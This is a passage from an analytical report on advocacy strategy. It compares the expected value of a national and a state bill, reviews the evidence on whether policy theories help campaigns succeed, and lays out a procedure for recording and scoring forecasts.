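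The research should focus on how much more likely the state bill is to pass than the national bill. Because the national bill is worth ten times as much, the state bill is better only if it is more than ten times as likely to pass. It is five times as likely on present estimates, so the ranking would reverse only if the true ratio were more than double the estimate. If the staff overestimate both bills' chances by the same factor, the ranking stays the same.

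Few facts are likely to change the ratio that much, but the position of the people in power could, because the odds of change in the Washington study differed greatly with the administration's position. The organisation should therefore first ask officials close to the national government and the state governor whether the government supports the national bill and the governor supports the state bill. If the government opposed the national bill, and its chance fell to 1%, the state bill would be better. If the governor opposed the state bill, and its chance fell to 5%, the national bill would be six times as good.

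Each legislature's record would also help, because some states let far more bills out of committee than others. Cairney thinks smaller-scale policymaking seems to give entrepreneurs more opportunities, which is a modest reason to suspect that the 15% is too low. But we can't tell from this whether the true figure is 20% or 40%.

The values of the two bills are uncertain too. Guiraudon's findings suggest that estimates should include the possible harm from moving to a wider venue. If the national campaign also had a 4% chance of provoking a law that overrode good state rules, and that law did 50 units of harm, the campaign's expected value would fall by 2 to 1, below the state bill's 1.5.

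Other states might copy the state bill. To close the original gap, its passage would have to lead, on average, to one more state law also worth 10 units. Suppose the state has six neighbours, each with a 4% chance of adopting the law each year. If the effect that Desmarais and colleagues estimated for bordering states is causal, the state's adoption would lead to only about 0.4 extra laws among them over ten years, too few to close the gap on their own.

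While the answer remains unclear, the organisation could put off choosing between the bills and start with work that both need, such as drafting a definition of "enough trained staff" and finding out how ministries use AI.

### Has anyone shown that theory helps advocates win?

Nobody seems to have shown that advocates who use these theories win more often than those who don't. *Pathways for Change* suggests several uses for theories, such as testing a campaign's assumptions and helping partners notice where they disagree, but it doesn't compare the results of campaigns that did and didn't use them.

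Such a comparison would be hard to make fairly. The guide suggests that ACF may be useful when advocates have a sympathetic administration in office and a strong group of allies. Almost any strategy should work better under those conditions, so if the campaigns that used ACF won more often, the conditions might fully explain the difference.

The guide also suggests that advocates may do better working within one broad theory than within several at once. This seems to conflict with Tetlock's finding that experts who relied on one big idea made worse forecasts. But a campaign needs a consistent plan more than a forecaster does, so the organisation could build its campaign around one theory and use several to judge how likely it is to succeed.

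In a 2011 Stanford Social Innovation Review article on why advocacy is hard to evaluate, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions. Both campaigns lasted many years and had a lot of money, broad coalitions and business support. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". Someone who studied only the health campaign could easily have concluded that its methods guaranteed success.

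They also argued that good tactics lose their effect because opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with telephone calls was once an effective sign of public support, but it became nearly useless once everyone did it. Strategic lawsuits were a powerful new tool in the 1970s, until the organisations they targeted learned to fight back. Advice based on policy theories may have the same weakness, since opponents can study those theories too.

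For these reasons, Teles and Schmitt advised foundations to spread their money across many strategies and judge the results together over a long period. They also recommended evaluating advocates, for instance on how well they adapt, rather than single campaigns. This is sensible advice for a large foundation. If it funded 20 independent campaigns, each with a 3% chance of success, it would have about a 46% chance of winning at least one. An organisation with four policy staff can't run that many campaigns, and would learn little about its own skill from winning or losing one. The recommendation to judge advocates is also largely untested. Levine's *how to evaluate advocacy* praises Teles and Schmitt's paper but describes it as "largely free of data" and based on their own experience.

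Barkhorn, Huttner and Blau replied that a structured method can improve on intuition. They list nine conditions for a successful campaign, including an open policy window, a feasible solution and powerful inside champions. Users can simply tick the conditions that are present or score each from 1 to 5. They can also convert the scores into likelihoods for three stages and multiply them:

chance of success = chance of reaching the agenda × chance of adoption × chance of implementation

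A campaign's contribution is the amount by which it raises the chance of success. Suppose the Continuity Bill has a 50% chance of reaching the agenda and, if adopted, a 60% chance of being put into practice. If a campaign would raise the bill's chance of adoption once on the agenda from 10% to 20%, the overall chance of success would rise from 3% to 6%, a contribution of three percentage points. Multiplying that by the bill's value and dividing by the campaign's cost gives the return on the money.

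This makes the assumptions easy to see, but errors multiply along with the estimates. If each of the three likelihoods is 30% too high, the result is about 2.2 times what it should be, enough to reverse the choice between the national and state bills. The scoring can also hide a fatal weakness. It averages five conditions to estimate the chance of adoption, so a campaign that scores 5 on four of them and 1 on inside champions still averages 4.2, even though a bill that nobody with authority supports may have almost no chance. The simple checklist avoids this problem because it keeps the missing condition visible.

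Barkhorn, Huttner and Blau acknowledge that the estimates usually have large margins of error. They report that the Western Energy Project estimated its involvement would raise the chance of success from about one in five to about one in two. They also report an estimate that one state had a 90% chance of raising its renewable energy requirement with a foundation's support. But they don't compare a set of such estimates with what happened, so readers can't tell whether events given a 90% chance occurred 90% of the time. They developed the method at a consultancy that uses it with clients, which gives them a reason to see it favourably.

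A proper test of whether using a theory helps advocates win would need many campaigns. Suppose advocates normally win 5% of the time and using the theory would double that to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, researchers would need about 435 campaigns that used the theory and 435 that did not. They would also have to assign the theory at random, because stronger organisations might otherwise be more likely to choose it.

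### Keeping a record of forecasts

An organisation can't run hundreds of campaigns, but it can make many forecasts and learn from them fairly quickly. The procedure has four steps.

1. **Write the forecast down.** It should name an event, a deadline and a probability, such as "The finance ministry will publicly support the staffing clause by 30 June: 20%." Laws pass too rarely to provide much practice, so most of the forecasts should cover hearings, committee votes and officials' decisions. The staff should record the base rate beside each one.
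2. **State what would count against the reasoning.** Suppose the staff expect the bill to fail because the finance ministry can block it. If the ministry agrees to the bill and it still fails, the ministry was not the only obstacle. They should also write down what would make them change venue, for instance evidence that the state bill is more than ten times as likely to pass as the national one.
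3. **Score the forecasts on a fixed date.** Someone outside the campaign should decide what happened and compare the Brier score with the score from using base rates alone. Groups of forecasts can reveal overconfidence. If the staff give 20 independent events a 30% chance each and only two happen, they were probably too optimistic, because accurate forecasts would produce a result that low less than 4% of the time.
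4. **Revise the estimates and keep the old ones.** One failed forecast is seldom a good reason to abandon a strategy, but repeated errors in the same direction are a reason to change the estimates. Keeping the earlier versions prevents people from remembering that they knew the answer all along.

A correct forecast doesn't necessarily mean the staff are making progress. Teles and Schmitt warn that an early success can satisfy politicians who want to move on, exhaust supporters or provoke opponents. If a committee holds a hearing on the date the staff expected, that supports their judgement about the committee, but the bill may be no closer to becoming law.

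It would also be wise to keep this record separate from reports to funders. In the interview with Firetail, Teles distinguishes between measuring to improve an organisation's own work and measuring for an audit, and worries that the first can become the second once donors start looking. Staff who expect a funder to judge them on their forecasts may be tempted to write 40% when they believe the chance is 20%.

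The same record can show whether a theory improves the forecasts. For each event, a staff member could write one probability using only the base rate and the latest news, and a second after working through ACF or PET. After about 50 forecasts, the organisation could compare the two sets of scores. If the second set was no better, the staff could stop using the theory to adjust probabilities but still use it to work out whom to call.
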